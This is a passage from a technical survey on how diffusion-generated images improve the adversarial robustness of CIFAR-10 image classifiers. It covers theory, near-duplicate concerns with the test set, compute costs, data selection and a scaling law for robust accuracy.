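Images from a diffusion model trained on the 50,000 original CIFAR-10 images can raise a network's robust accuracy by about ten points, even though the model's only information about horses or trucks comes from those original images and the assumptions built into its design. Sampling from the model adds only random numbers.

In the Gaussian model described earlier, generated data would be useless. The learner averages the labelled points to get a classifier *θ*. If it then fits a Gaussian to each class, centred on *θ* and −*θ*, draws a million new points and averages those, the new average would be very close to *θ*, the classifier it already had.

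For real images, there are two possible explanations. The generator's design may include a correct assumption about images that the classifier's training lacks. Or adversarial training may fail to use all the information in the original images, so the same information helps when it is presented again as generated images.

### Information that training leaves unused

In their 2021 paper, Gowal and colleagues tried a deliberately crude generator, a separate Gaussian fitted to the 5,000 training images of each CIFAR-10 class. The fit captures only the average image and how each pair of colour values varies together, so its samples are extremely blurry. They drew 100,000 samples per class and trained a WRN-28-10 on a mix of these and the original images.

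Robust accuracy rose in every tested mixture with between 50% and 90% original images. The best mixture, with 80%, reached 55.37%, compared with 54.44% for original images alone. Robust accuracy fell when less than half the images were original. The gain of 0.93 points is small, and ten runs without generated images varied by about 0.4 points, but chance is unlikely to explain an improvement across the whole 50% to 90% range.

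Stronger evidence comes from a network trained on a million DDPM-generated images and no original ones, which was more robust than a network trained on the 50,000 originals. The DDPM had learned from those same originals, so adversarial training on the originals must fail to capture something that the DDPM either extracts from them or adds through its design.

### How close the samples are to the training images

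Gowal and colleagues argue that useful samples should complement the training set, coming from the same distribution as the training images without duplicating them. To measure this, they took 10,000 images from each generator and found each image's nearest neighbour among the training images, the test images and the other images from the same generator. They compared images by their features in Inception, an image classifier, because these reflect content better than raw colour values do. With an ideal generator, the nearest neighbour would be equally likely to come from each of the three sets.

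For comparison, they included mixup, which blends pairs of training images.

| Source of images | Neighbour is a training image | Neighbour is a test image | Neighbour is from the same source | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| mixup | 90.34% | 3.91% | 5.75% | – |
| Gaussian fit | 0.13% | 0.22% | 99.65% | 55.37% |
| VDVAE | 11.97% | 12.14% | 75.89% | 55.51% |
| BigGAN | 14.97% | 14.81% | 70.22% | 55.99% |
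| StyleGAN2 | 28.13% | 27.22% | 44.65% | 58.17% |
| DDPM | 29.29% | 29.17% | 41.54% | 60.73% |

Mixup images stay close to the training set, which may be why mixup did little for robustness in earlier work. DDPM comes closest to the ideal, and classifiers are also more robust when trained on images from generators whose samples have fewer neighbours among themselves.

However, the differences in the table don't closely match the differences in robustness. StyleGAN2 has nearly the same neighbours as DDPM, but its images clearly help less. Gowal and colleagues suggest that StyleGAN2 slightly memorised the training set, since more of its samples have a training image than a test image as their neighbour, but with 10,000 samples this difference of 0.91 points could easily be chance. VDVAE is much closer to the ideal than the Gaussian fit, but improves robust accuracy by only 0.14 points more.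 CutMix, which also recombines training images, improved robustness in experiments by Rebuffi and colleagues. Complementing the training set therefore seems useful, but it can't be the whole explanation.

### When would generated images be enough?

Gowal and colleagues also worked out when training on generated images alone would produce the best possible robust classifier. They state four conditions:

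1. The classifier that supplies the pseudo-labels is right about every realistic image.
2. The generator produces realistic images with the same probabilities as the true distribution.
3. The generator never produces an unrealistic image that is an adversarial example for the labelling classifier.
4. The generator has some chance of producing images from every region of the realistic ones.

If the network has limited capacity, conditions 1 and 2 are sufficient. A small network can't fit everything, so its training data should contain each kind of image as often as it occurs in reality. If capacity and computing power are unlimited, conditions 1, 3 and 4 are sufficient. Such a network can learn the right answer for a kind of image even if only one sample in a billion is of that kind.

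Gowal and colleagues explain the benefit of the blurry samples this way. A Gaussian gives every possible image some probability, so it meets condition 4 but, strictly speaking, breaks condition 3. If it produced an altered image of a frog that the labelling classifier mistook for a truck, the network would learn to label nearby images as trucks. But random sampling hardly ever produces such an image, since even attacks that can query a model need thousands of attempts to find one.

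The conditions don't explain why generated images help, because condition 1 assumes perfect labels for images that nobody has labelled, and a generator trained on 50,000 images can't fully meet condition 2. They do suggest that larger networks should be less affected by a poor generator. Gowal and colleagues tested this by treating BigGAN's images as real, which gave them as many "real" images as they wanted. They trained networks on 99% Gaussian samples and 1% BigGAN samples, then attacked the networks on 10,000 new BigGAN images. When the 1% included all ten classes, WRN-70-16 was 17.37 points more robust than the much smaller ResNet-18. When they trained on BigGAN samples alone, the difference shrank and all the networks made few errors.

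### More than a cure for overfitting

Generated images prevent robust overfitting, but this accounts for only part of their benefit. In Wang and colleagues' experiments, adding 500,000 EDM images raised robust accuracy at the end of training by 17.5 points. About 9.1 of those points are accuracy that would otherwise have been lost to robust overfitting. The other 8.4 are a gain over the best epoch without generated images, so early stopping could not have provided them.

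A network may already be overfitting before its best epoch, and new images could reduce that too. But the content of the images must matter as well as their novelty, because a million BigGAN images helped far less than a million DDPM images, even though both sets were equally new to the network.

### Assumptions built into the generator

BigGAN, VDVAE, StyleGAN2 and DDPM all learned from the same CIFAR-10 training set, so the differences in how much their images improve robustness must come from the models' design and training. This is the best experimental evidence that a generator contributes something beyond its training data.

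*Why Do Artificially Generated Data Help Adversarial Robustness?* (Xing, Song and Cheng, 2022) gives an example in which the contribution can be calculated. The inputs are lists of *d* numbers drawn from a Gaussian with an unknown covariance matrix, which describes how the entries vary together. Entries far apart in the list are almost unrelated.

A generator that estimates the matrix directly from *n* points has a squared error proportional to *d*/*n*. A generator that assumes weak long-range correlations can do much better. Its error shrinks in proportion to

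$$n^{-2a/(2a+1)}$$

where *a* describes how quickly the correlations fade with distance. With *d* = 3,072, *n* = 50,000 and *a* = 1, the two expressions are about 0.06 and 0.0007, ignoring constants. The second generator learned from the same points, but its samples are far more accurate because its assumption is correct. Ordinary adversarial training has no obvious way to use this assumption, so the classifier benefits from it only through the generated samples.

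Image generators exploit the fact that neighbouring pixels in photographs are more closely related than distant ones. But the Wide ResNets in these experiments also process images in small neighbourhoods, so generated images would not add this assumption. Nobody has yet identified which assumptions of a diffusion model make its images so useful.

### What the labelling classifier contributes

The robust network could also be learning from the classifier that supplies the pseudo-labels, since that classifier is usually more accurate on unaltered images.

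But the labelling classifier doesn't have to be more accurate than the robust network. Gowal and colleagues raised the robust accuracy of WRN-70-16 by 2.7 points using a labelling classifier much less accurate than the robust networks. The largest sets of EDM images needed no labelling classifier at all.

Xing and colleagues offer a reason why labelling errors do less harm in adversarial training than in ordinary training. In linear regression with Gaussian inputs, let *θ*₀ be the weights of the best ordinary model and Σ the covariance matrix of the inputs. Under an ℓ2 attack, the best model has the weights

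$$\theta_\epsilon = \left(I + \lambda\,\Sigma^{-1}\right)^{-1}\theta_0$$

where *I* is the identity matrix and *λ* is a positive number that depends on the strength of the attack. The best ordinary model depends only on how the labels relate to the inputs. The best robust model also depends on Σ, which describes the inputs themselves, and inputs without labels provide information about Σ.

In a direction where the inputs have variance *s*, the formula multiplies the labelling model's weight by *s*/(*s* + *λ*), and any error in that weight by the same factor, as long as *λ* stays the same. If *s* and *λ* are both 1, the weight and its error are halved. Without an attack, *λ* is zero and the errors carry over in full, so a model trained on unlimited pseudo-labelled data would reproduce the labelling model, mistakes included. This fits the finding of Carmon and colleagues that their extra images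 hardly improved an ordinary classifier but greatly improved a robust one.

Xing and colleagues call the error that comes from wrong pseudo-labels the label cost. The rest of the error, the generator cost, depends on how well the generated inputs match the real ones. It disappears with a perfect generator and unlimited samples. A few samples from a poor generator can help by reducing random error, but many samples pull the classifier towards the wrong distribution unless training gives them less weight. This may be why the blurry Gaussian samples worked best when they made up only a fifth of the training images.

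One experiment measured the effect of weighting on a small task, telling airplanes from cars with 1,000 labelled CIFAR-10 images. It added 2,000 unlabelled photographs, half of which showed neither airplanes nor cars, to imitate a generator of mixed quality. Robust accuracy was 76.1% when all images had equal weight and 79.6% with the best weight. With 18,000 unlabelled photographs, the weight mattered less, and robust accuracy was 86.2% with equal weight and 87.5% with the best weight.

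The theory has a serious gap, however. Its main theorem assumes that the generator is independent of the labelled training data, but in the standard recipe the generator and the classifier learn from the same images. Only the covariance example covers that case. Xing's *Adversarial Training in High-Dimensional Regression* (2025) extends the analysis of pseudo-labelled data to two-layer neural networks, which are still far simpler than a Wide ResNet.

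### What changes inside the classifier

Huang and colleagues examined how generated images change a network's internal representation, the list of numbers from which its last layer chooses a label. They used principal component analysis to find the directions in which these lists vary most across images, then kept only those directions and measured accuracy again. They did this for WRN-28-10 networks trained with and without generated images, and with and without their alignment method.

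| Training | Directions needed for 99% of the original clean accuracy | Directions that give the highest robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Original images | 14 | 9 |
| Original images, with alignment | 42 | 22 |
| Plus generated images | 11 | 11 |
| Plus generated images, with alignment | 15 | 23 |

The network trained only on original images had its highest robust accuracy with nine directions, but it needed 14 for clean accuracy. Some directions that help classify unaltered images therefore seem to make the network easier to attack. With generated images, 11 directions were best for robust accuracy and also enough for clean accuracy, so there was no longer a trade-off between the two.

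Huang and colleagues suggest that the network needs fewer directions because diffusion-generated images are easier to classify than real ones. This difference may be useful, since Deng and colleagues describe settings in which unlabelled data from a shifted distribution improve robustness more than data from the original distribution. In the Gaussian model, for example, a learner could estimate *μ* from fewer points if they had the same centres but less noise.

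But a compact representation can't explain why a network is robust, because alignment increases the number of directions and also improves robustness. The measurements describe networks after training, so they don't show what caused the change.

On ImageNet, Huang and colleagues used a sparse autoencoder to rebuild each representation from a small number of separate features. This worked better for networks trained with generated images, which suggests that their features overlap less. Some researchers hypothesize that attacks exploit overlapping features.

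Huang and colleagues doubt that image quality is the main reason generated images help. Quality has some effect, but when Wang and colleagues improved only the sampling procedure of a fixed diffusion model, robust accuracy rose by about one point, much less than the total gain from generated images.

### Are the generated images too close to the test set?

Pan, Tang and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking RobustBench*, argue that part of the gain may not be real. They compared large generated datasets with the CIFAR-10-style test sets on which the leaderboard relies, and they make three claims:

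- Generated datasets are much more similar to the test set than the original training data are, when similarity is measured on image features.
- The test images that benefit most from generated data are those with the most similar generated images.
- Training on a small share of the generated images, such as the 1% most similar to the test set, can make a network about as robust as training on all of them.

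Pan and colleagues conclude that networks effectively train on near-duplicates of test images. They call this an "implicit information advantage" and say benchmarks may therefore overestimate these networks' robustness on new images. They want different evaluation procedures and more openness about training data.

In the standard recipe, the generator is trained without the test set, so a generated image that closely resembles a test image is not a leak in the usual sense. With Tiny Images, by contrast, actual near-copies of test images could end up in the training data. A generator can produce a near-copy of a test image only if it has learned enough from the training images to do so. If it can do the same for any new image of a horse or a truck, it has learned the distribution well, and the benefit should extend to new images.

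Some of the similarity also comes from having more images. Among 50 million images, the one most similar to a given test image will usually be closer than the best match among 50,000, even if all of them are new photographs. If image features vary in about 20 independent ways, having a thousand times as many images shortens the distance to the nearest one by roughly 30%. When Gowal and colleagues compared sets of equal size, samples from the DDPM they tested were no more likely to have a test image as their nearest neighbour than a training image (29.17% against 29.29%).

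One would expect this link between similarity and benefit with any training data, since networks generally do better on images that resemble their training examples. The link would also appear if the generator were good at producing typical images and poor at producing unusual ones.

The result with 1% of the images is more striking, but choosing that 1% requires the test images, so the selection adds information about the test set that the full generated set did not have. The result shows that a small set of images chosen for this test can work very well, but not that the same images produced the gain from the full set.

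The size of the full set also affects how surprising the result is. If the set has 50 million images, one percent is 500,000. Wang and colleagues used that many EDM images, not chosen for their similarity to the test set, and came within two points of their result with 50 million after equally long training. One percent of a million is only 10,000 images, which would normally add very little. The result should therefore be compared with that of a random selection of the same size.

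### What a fresh test set would show

If generated images help only because they resemble particular test images, the gain should shrink on a test set that played no part in the comparison. CIFAR-10.1 is a suitable test set because it contains 2,000 new images in the same ten classes, taken from Tiny Images, the collection that CIFAR-10 came from.

*OODRobustBench* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2023) came close to running this test two years before the critique. It measured the robustness of hundreds of networks on data that differ from the training set. Half of its combined score comes from four image sets: CIFAR-10.1, the similar CIFAR-10.2, and two sets of shrunken ImageNet pictures, one of photographs and one of artistic renditions. The other half comes from CIFAR-10 test images with added noise, blur, fog and other distortions. It used an attack that is faster than AutoAttack and gives nearly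 identical results.

Three of the networks were WRN-70-16 models that differ mainly in their extra data:

| Extra data | Robust accuracy on the CIFAR-10 test set | Robust accuracy on the shifted data |
|---|---|---|
| none | 57.24% | 35.90% |
| DDPM images | 66.24% | 42.76% |
| external images | 66.03% | 42.58% |

DDPM images added 9.0 points on the usual test set and 6.9 on the shifted data, so about three quarters of the gain remained. External images kept the same proportion. Robust accuracy generally rises more slowly on the shifted data, and both networks did slightly better there than the trend across all the CIFAR-10 models predicts. If much of the benefit of DDPM images came from a special similarity to the CIFAR-10 test set, they should have lost a larger share of it on the shifted data than real photographs did.

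The network that Wang and colleagues trained with 50 million EDM images did less well by this measure. It led the network trained with external images by 4.7 points on the CIFAR-10 test set but by only 1.9 on the shifted data, where the trend implies a lead of about 3.3. This would be expected if the generated images' similarity to the test set had slightly inflated the network's score there. But the two networks also differ in training length and other settings, and the external images may have given their network an advantage on CIFAR-10.1 and CIFAR-10.2, which come from the same collection.

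Li and colleagues did not set out to test Pan and colleagues' claim, and their combined score mixes new images with altered versions of the old test images. Croce and colleagues had already found that robust accuracy on CIFAR-10.1 and other shifted data correlates closely with robust accuracy on CIFAR-10. But a correlation across many networks could hide a modest advantage for those trained on generated images.

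A more decisive experiment would train one network after removing the generated images most similar to the CIFAR-10 test set, and a second after removing the same number of generated images at random. If the first network did worse than the second on CIFAR-10 but equally well on CIFAR-10.1, the similar images had inflated the benchmark score. If the two networks did equally well on both test sets, near-duplicates would not explain the gain. CIFAR-10.1 has only 2,000 images, so a robust accuracy near 50% has a standard error of about 1.1 points. That is precise enough to confirm a nine-point gain, but an inflation of one or two points would be hard to detect without a larger test set.

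## What does the extra data cost, and when do the gains level off?

Training the most robust CIFAR-10 network took about 1,000 times as many arithmetic operations as a typical adversarial training run on the original images. The network has ten times as many weights as WRN-28-10, the usual choice in the experiments above, and it processed 100 times as many images. Its robust accuracy of 73.71% is about 19 points higher than WRN-28-10 reaches without extra data, but the early gains took far less computation than the later ones.

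### The cost of one training step

A step of ordinary training consists of a forward pass, in which the network computes its prediction, and a backward pass, which works out how to adjust each weight. The backward pass takes about twice as much work, so the whole step costs as much as three forward passes. Bartoldson and colleagues count 27 for a step of adversarial training with the TRADES loss and ten attack steps:

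| Part of the step | Cost in forward passes |
|---|---|
| Prediction for the clean image, which the attack needs | 1 |
| Ten attack steps, at two each | 20 |
| Predictions for the clean and attacked images, for the loss | 2 |
| Backward pass through both predictions | 4 |

An attack step takes as much compute as two forward passes instead of three because it needs a gradient only for the image, not the weights. Adversarial training takes nine times as much compute per step as ordinary training, and the attack uses more than three quarters of it. Attacks with fewer steps would need less compute, but Ghosh and colleagues note that the known methods of this kind produce less robust models.

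### The cost of a whole run

For the Wide ResNets they trained, Bartoldson and colleagues found that a simple formula gives the total to within 1%:

$$\text{operations} \approx 7822 \times N \times D$$

*N* is the number of weights and *D* is the number of images processed, counting repeats. The constant is large because a convolutional network applies each weight at many positions in the image. A Wide ResNet uses each weight at about 145 positions on average, with one multiplication and one addition at each. That makes about 290 operations per weight in each forward pass, and there are 27 forward passes.

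The record network, WRN-94-16, has 366 million weights and processed 500 million images, so training it took about 1.4 × 10²¹ operations. The table applies the formula to other runs.

| Network | Generated images | Weights | Images processed | Operations | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| WRN-28-10 | none | 36.5 million | 5 million | 1.4 × 10¹⁸ | about 54% |
| WRN-28-10 | 20 million | 36.5 million | 120 million | 3.4 × 10¹⁹ | 67.31% |
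| WRN-70-16 | 50 million | 267 million | 100 million | 2.1 × 10²⁰ | 70.69% |
| WRN-82-8 | 300 million | 79 million | about 340 million | 2.1 × 10²⁰ | 71.59% |
| WRN-94-16 | 300 million | 366 million | 500 million | 1.4 × 10²¹ | 73.71% |

The first row assumes 100 epochs, because without extra data such a network peaks before then. The second row takes 24 times as much computation as the first and adds 13 points. The last row takes 42 times as much as the second and adds another six.

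Bartoldson and colleagues equate 10³⁰ operations with 3,000 years on 25,000 H100 or MI300 processors, which implies about 4 × 10¹⁴ operations per second on each. At that speed, the largest run would keep one processor busy for about 39 days. Real training runs are usually slower, so a few months is more realistic. The run is modest by the standards of language models, using about a thirtieth of the compute they estimate for Llama 7B, a small model from 2023. But a research group also needs compute for the runs that lead up to the final one, and Bartoldson and colleagues' whole study took more than 10²² operations, at least seven times as many as the largest run.

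### Making and storing the images

Ghosh and colleagues generated about 71 images per second with a DDPM on one A100 processor, so a million images took 3.9 hours and 100 million would take 16 days. At the same rate, the 300 million images used to train the record network would take 49 days, about as long as the training took. An EDM needs fewer steps per image, so the actual time was probably shorter.

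Unlike training, image generation has to happen only once for the whole field. Wang and colleagues released their images, and Huang and colleagues reused up to 50 million of them. Storage is a smaller problem. An uncompressed CIFAR-10 image takes up 3,072 bytes, so 300 million need about 0.9 terabytes, compared with 154 megabytes for the original training set.

Most of the extra computation therefore comes from processing more images through larger networks. *New Paradigm of Adversarial Training* (2024) calls this extra computation "dramatic" and says that the method of Wang and colleagues needs at least 400 epochs. Its own method, which gives the classifier additional dummy classes, used a million of the same generated images with a shorter, simpler training procedure. It achieved higher clean accuracy than the longer run and competitive robust accuracy, so some of the usual training time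 may be avoidable.

### Selecting images near the decision boundary

Training takes longer with extra images because the network keeps improving for more epochs. Ghosh and colleagues trained WRN-28-10 on CIFAR-10 with different numbers of extra images from Tiny Images. An epoch is again 50,000 images, so the time per epoch stays the same. Robust accuracy peaked after about 75 epochs with no extra images, 100 epochs with 50,000 and 185 epochs with all 500,000.

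They hoped to get the same robustness from fewer images by choosing those near the decision boundary, where a small perturbation is most likely to change the answer. Attacking every image to find out which ones are close would be too expensive, so they use a shortcut:

1. Train an ordinary classifier on the labelled images. The method needs one anyway to supply pseudo-labels.
2. Pass every extra image through it and record the numbers in its second-to-last layer. These numbers give the image a position in "latent space", where similar images lie close together.
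3. Divide the images into clusters with *k*-means, an algorithm that groups nearby points and finds the centre of each group.
4. For each image, calculate the difference between its distances to the nearest and second-nearest centres.
5. Keep the images with the smallest differences, then add some randomly chosen ones.

An image that is 5.0 units from the centre of a cluster of cats and 5.2 from the centre of a cluster of dogs is a good candidate because the two distances differ by only 0.2. A frog image that is 2 units from its nearest centre and 9 from the next has a difference of 7, so it would be included only if it were picked at random. The random images are important because training only on borderline cases leads to overfitting. When Ghosh and colleagues kept 200,000 of one million generated images, the best mixture was 40% borderline and 60% random.

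The next table shows their CIFAR-10 results under AutoAttack. The extra images were either 500,000 real ones or a million generated by a DDPM. The training times exclude the time spent generating images, and those in the last two rows are calculated from the number of epochs.

| Extra images used | Real: robust accuracy | Real: hours | Generated: robust accuracy | Generated: hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
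| none | 49.2% | 10.7 | 49.2% | 10.7 |
| 20%, chosen at random | 54.2% | 14.3 | 54.2% | 14.3 |
| 20%, chosen by clustering | 57.8% | 14.8 | 57.2% | 15.3 |
| all, full training | 58.6% | 28.5 | 58.4% | 57.1 |
| all, stopped at epoch 100 | 57.6% | about 14 | 55.9% | about 14 |
| all, full training with a smoother schedule | 59.8% | about 28 | 59.9% | about 57 |

With the same number of extra images, selecting them by clustering gave 3.0 to 3.6 points more than choosing them at random. On SVHN, a selected tenth of the extra real images gave 75.2%, compared with 75.3% for all of them and 73.0% for a random tenth. Ghosh and colleagues conclude from these results that their method needs five to ten times fewer extra images.

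They also report that it cuts the total runtime by a factor of three to four. This holds for generated images, but with real images on CIFAR-10 the factor is only about two. Both comparisons are between a network trained on the selected images for 100 epochs and one trained on all the images for 200 or 400 epochs.

Ghosh and colleagues also stopped the full-data run at epoch 100, which makes the comparison fairer. With real images, that run reached 57.6%, compared with 57.8% for selected images, in about the same time. Selection therefore reduced the amount of data used but hardly shortened training. With generated images, selection was still 1.3 points better for the same amount of training.

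The learning-rate schedule matters too. The main experiments lowered the learning rate in sudden drops. When Ghosh and colleagues lowered it smoothly instead, training on all the images did 2.0 points better than training on the selected real images with sudden drops, and 2.7 points better than training on the selected generated ones. They do not report results for the selected images with the smooth schedule, which might have improved those too. So a fifth of the data has only been shown to give nearly the same robustness with the weaker, sudden-drop schedule.

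### Generating only the useful images

Selecting from a generated set has an obvious inefficiency, since someone has to generate all the images before discarding most of them. Ghosh and colleagues therefore fine-tune the diffusion model to produce borderline images directly. They add the difference between the two distances to its training loss:

$$L_{\text{total}} = L_{\text{diffusion}} + \lambda\,(d_2 - d_1)$$

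Here *d*₁ and *d*₂ are an image's distances to its nearest and second-nearest centres, and *λ* sets how strongly the model favours images between clusters. About 10 to 20 epochs of fine-tuning are enough. More epochs make the images hard to recognise and less varied.

The fine-tuning took 26 minutes and generating 200,000 images took 46. The whole process took 15.7 hours, compared with 19.1 hours for generating a million images and selecting a fifth of them, and 61.0 hours for generating a million and using them all. Robust accuracy was 57.4%, about the same as with selection. The time saved should grow with larger sets, which take days to generate, but Ghosh and colleagues did not test sets of more than a million images. The method also has several settings to tune, which requires additional training runs.

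A test on chest X-rays gives only weak evidence that the method works on other kinds of data. Training with a selected tenth of the extra images gave 56% robust accuracy, compared with 53% for a random tenth. The test set contained about 170 images, so the difference is about five X-rays.

### Which images can training do without?

Other researchers have tried different rules for discarding images, and their advice conflicts.

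Nieth, Altstidl and colleagues (2024), in *Large-Scale Dataset Pruning in Adversarial Training through Data Importance Extrapolation*, keep the images on which the network's confidence in the correct label fluctuates most during training. Because measuring this for every image would mean training on all of them first, they measured it on the original images and 100,000 generated ones, then gave each remaining generated image the average score of its nearest neighbours.

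WRN-28-10 reached 63.56% when trained on one million images selected from two million generated ones, compared with 63.13% for a random million. Selecting images without regard to class balance did worse than random selection, at 62.29%. The compared runs used the same number of training steps, so discarding images did not shorten training.

The original images were much harder to do without. Removing a random quarter of the 50,000 lowered robust accuracy from 54.19% to 47.58%, while removing the lowest-scoring quarter lowered it only to 52.58%. However, removing the lowest-scoring half did more harm than removing a random half.

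Maroto and Frossard (2024), in *PUMA*, trained a small network, ResNet-18, with a million EDM images and tested it with a single gradient attack. The differences between their strategies are small:

| Images removed | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| none | 87.87% | 58.57% |
| random 22% | 87.64% | 58.27% |
| easiest 22% | 88.87% | 57.40% |
| hardest 12% | 86.05% | 58.40% |

Randomly removing more than a fifth of the training images lowered the score by only 0.3 points, which suggests that each additional image contributes little at this scale. Removing hard images had helped in earlier work without generated data. Here it helped early in training, but by the end it did worse than removing the same number at random.

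Maroto and Frossard attribute the harm from removing easy images to mislabelled training data. If an image is already close to another class, the attack can push it across the true boundary, making its original label wrong. Removing easy images makes these cases a larger share of the training data. Their method, PUMA, removes easy images but also weakens the attack on images near the boundary. Clean accuracy rose to 91.37% while robust accuracy stayed at 58.53%. Most of this improvement came from adjusting the attack rather than from removing data.

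Ramesh, Roy and colleagues (2025), in *The Easy Path to Robustness*, recommend the opposite, keeping the easy images. They rank images by the average size of the loss gradient with respect to the pixels. A small gradient means that a small change to the image has little effect on the loss. With TRADES, their subsets gave up to 5% higher robust accuracy than subsets chosen by other methods. But most of those methods are designed for clean accuracy, so the result does not show that easy images alone can replace the full set.

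Part of the disagreement may come from the amount of data. In a simplified linear model, Maroto and Frossard found that hard images are more useful when data are plentiful, and Ramesh and colleagues used ordinary benchmark training sets. But this does not explain why Ghosh and colleagues found that the share of borderline images should be larger when there are fewer extra images. The papers also measure difficulty differently. Ghosh and colleagues use the latent space of an ordinary classifier, while Maroto and Frossard use distances to the boundary of a robust one, and an image can be easy for one classifier and hard for the other.

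### A scaling law for robustness

Scaling laws describe how results change as computation grows, whereas selection is meant to get more out of a fixed amount. Bartoldson and colleagues did 238 training runs using eight Wide ResNets with 6 to 316 million weights and 5 to 100 million generated images. The images came from seven generators or generator settings with FIDs between 1.65 and 35.54. In nearly all cases the network was trained on each image only once, so the results show the value of new images rather than repeated ones.

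Their main formula predicts the TRADES loss on the test set, which combines errors on clean and attacked images. With the fitted constants filled in, it is

$$L = \frac{6.69}{N^{0.24}} + \frac{9.89\,(1+\mathrm{FID})^{-0.28}}{D^{0.23}} + 0.48\,(1+\mathrm{FID})^{0.16}$$

The first term is the loss due to the network's limited size, and the second is the loss due to the limited number of images. Both shrink towards zero as *N* and *D* grow. The third is a floor that increasing *N* or *D* cannot lower. A worse FID raises this floor and shrinks the second term, so with poor images the loss levels off sooner and at a higher value.

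Bartoldson and colleagues fitted these constants to only some of the 238 runs. They fitted the basic ones to the 40 runs with the best generator, leaving out small networks trained on very large sets, and fitted the two exponents for FID to runs with three other image sets. The formula then accurately predicted the loss on two sets it had not been fitted to. It did poorly when they included the crudest images, so they also fitted a more complicated formula that covers all seven sets.

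A straight line converts the loss into robust accuracy:

$$\text{robust accuracy} = 1.2575 - 0.7496\,L$$

For the record network, with an FID of 1.65, the three terms are about 0.059, 0.075 and 0.561. They add up to 0.695, which corresponds to a predicted accuracy of 73.7% under a 40-step attack. Accuracy under that attack is usually about a point higher than under AutoAttack, so the network's 73.71% under AutoAttack is slightly better than predicted. One reason may be that an eighth of its training images were originals.

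More than four fifths of the predicted loss comes from the floor. The formula therefore predicts small gains from making the record run larger:

| Change to the record run | Computation | Predicted gain |
|---|---|---|
| ten times as many weights | 10 times | 1.9 points |
| ten times as many images | 10 times | 2.3 points |
| both | 100 times | 4.2 points |
| same number of images, but with an FID of 0 | unchanged | 4.3 points |

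Perfect images would be worth as much as a hundredfold increase in computation, if anyone could make them.

### Splitting the budget between network and data

Training compute depends on *N* × *D*, so a fixed compute budget allows a large network trained on few images or a small network trained on many. The best split minimises the predicted loss. For high-quality images, the best number of weights grows as the budget to the power 0.48, and the best number of images as the budget to the power 0.52. With ten times the budget, both should roughly triple.

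This split shifts towards data as image quality improves. Bartoldson and colleagues also estimated it without the formula, by finding the best combination among their runs at each budget. With the lowest-quality images, they estimated that a budget ten times as large was best used on a network 5.4 times as large and 1.9 times as many images. With images of FID 1.76, the factors were 3.6 and 2.7.

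By this standard, the previous record network, WRN-70-16, was too large for the number of images it had processed. Bartoldson and colleagues spent the same amount of computation on WRN-82-8, which has less than a third as many weights, and trained it on over three times as many images. The smaller network was 0.9 points more robust and takes less than a third of the computation to run. Using a network half the optimal size takes only about 10% more training computation, which is worthwhile for anyone who plans to use the network a lot.

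A network trained on 300 million generated images and no originals reached 71.7%. At this scale, training the classifier no longer requires the original photographs, although the generators still depend on them.

### The predicted plateau

With an unlimited network, unlimited images and an FID of 0, only the floor of 0.48 remains, which corresponds to about 90% robust accuracy. With images of today's quality, the floor is higher and the same formula gives a limit of about 84%.

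Accuracy approaches the limit very slowly. Even with perfect images, the formula predicts about 86% after 10²⁵ operations and 89% after 10³⁰. With 10³⁰ operations, one could train a network with about three trillion weights on 45 trillion images. Bartoldson and colleagues estimate that reaching human performance would take roughly 10³⁰ operations, and conclude that progress has to come from better algorithms and architectures, not from scale alone.

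The researchers also estimated human performance. AutoAttack had fooled the record network on 2,629 of the 10,000 test images. Three members of the research team classified the attacked versions of these images and were right about 64% of the time on average. If people would classify the other 7,371 images correctly, human accuracy would be 90.46%. GPT-4, which classified the same images, would score 85.31%.

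Some attacked images no longer match their labels. In one, a horse looks like a dog. Bartoldson and colleagues call an image invalid if fewer than two of the four participants, GPT-4 included, labelled it correctly and no human did so with high confidence. They found 727 invalid images, or 7.3% of the test set. For 39% of these, the network and most of the humans made the same mistake. Without the invalid images, the record network's robust accuracy would be 79.49%.

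The finding that some perturbations within 8/255 change what people see is convincing, but the exact share that do so is uncertain. Three colleagues from one team are a small sample. Their accuracy was also only about 25 points higher on the unaltered versions of the 2,629 images. They misread more than a tenth of those, so the attack cannot have caused all their errors.

Also, the attack was designed to fool the network rather than the participants. An attack aimed at human vision might find misleading perturbations for some of the other 7,371 images, so 90.46% is more likely to overestimate human robustness than to underestimate it.

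### How far can the extrapolation be trusted?

The formula has been accurate when extrapolating a short way. The record run was about six times as large as the largest run used to fit the formula, and the prediction was within about a point. But 10³⁰ operations is four billion times the largest run used in the fit, and near a plateau, a small error in predicted accuracy greatly changes the estimate of the compute needed. With the published constants, reaching 88% takes about 10²⁸ operations, while reaching 89% takes about 10³¹, a thousand times as many.

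The height of the plateau is also uncertain. The more complicated formula fits the runs about equally well but has a floor of 0.52, which corresponds to 87% instead of 90%. If that formula is correct, no amount of computation would reach 88% with this method. Both the predicted plateau and the human result could easily be off by several points, so their agreement is less impressive than it looks.

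The formula also extrapolates to perfect image quality, an FID of 0, from generators whose best FID was 1.65. It is doubtful that an FID of 0 would mean what the formula assumes, since generators with similar FIDs can differ in how much they improve robustness. The limit might be different with an unlimited supply of new photographs.

The law also describes only one family of networks trained by one method, and better methods can shift the whole curve. For example, Huang and colleagues' diffusion representation alignment added 0.7 points to a vision transformer's robust accuracy for about 4% more training time. If the formula applied to that network, the same gain would require about 70% more computation. One such improvement is far too small to close the gap, but it supports the view that the 10³⁰ estimate depends on current methods and is not a property of the problem.

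Results since 2024 have not exceeded the predicted limit or tested it at a larger scale. The record network was still first on RobustBench in April 2026, and *Lipschitz Thinking* described it as the state of the art in October. MeanSparse, a modification of this network, appeared to raise robust accuracy to 75.28% under AutoAttack, but an attack adapted to MeanSparse reduced this to 73.10%, below the original network's accuracy.

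For certified defences, *Lipschitz Thinking* describes a logarithmic relationship on CIFAR-10, in which each doubling of the training set adds about 5% to certified accuracy. For the record network, the formula of Bartoldson and colleagues predicts a gain of only 0.8 points from doubling the number of images. This suggests that certified defences are further from their limit, although their gains must also level off because accuracy cannot exceed 100%.

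Zimmerli, Aczel and colleagues (2025), in *The Impact of Scaling Training Data on Adversarial Robustness*, also found diminishing returns when they compared 36 vision models trained on 1.2 million to 22 billion images. Ten times as much data reduced the success rate of attacks by 3.2% on average, while a tenfold increase in model size reduced it by 13.4%. Some models trained on smaller, carefully selected datasets did better than others trained on much larger ones. The averages do not isolate the effect of data, because the models also differed in architecture and training method. Still, they give little reason to expect that more images alone would be enough.

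## Does the finding hold beyond small images?

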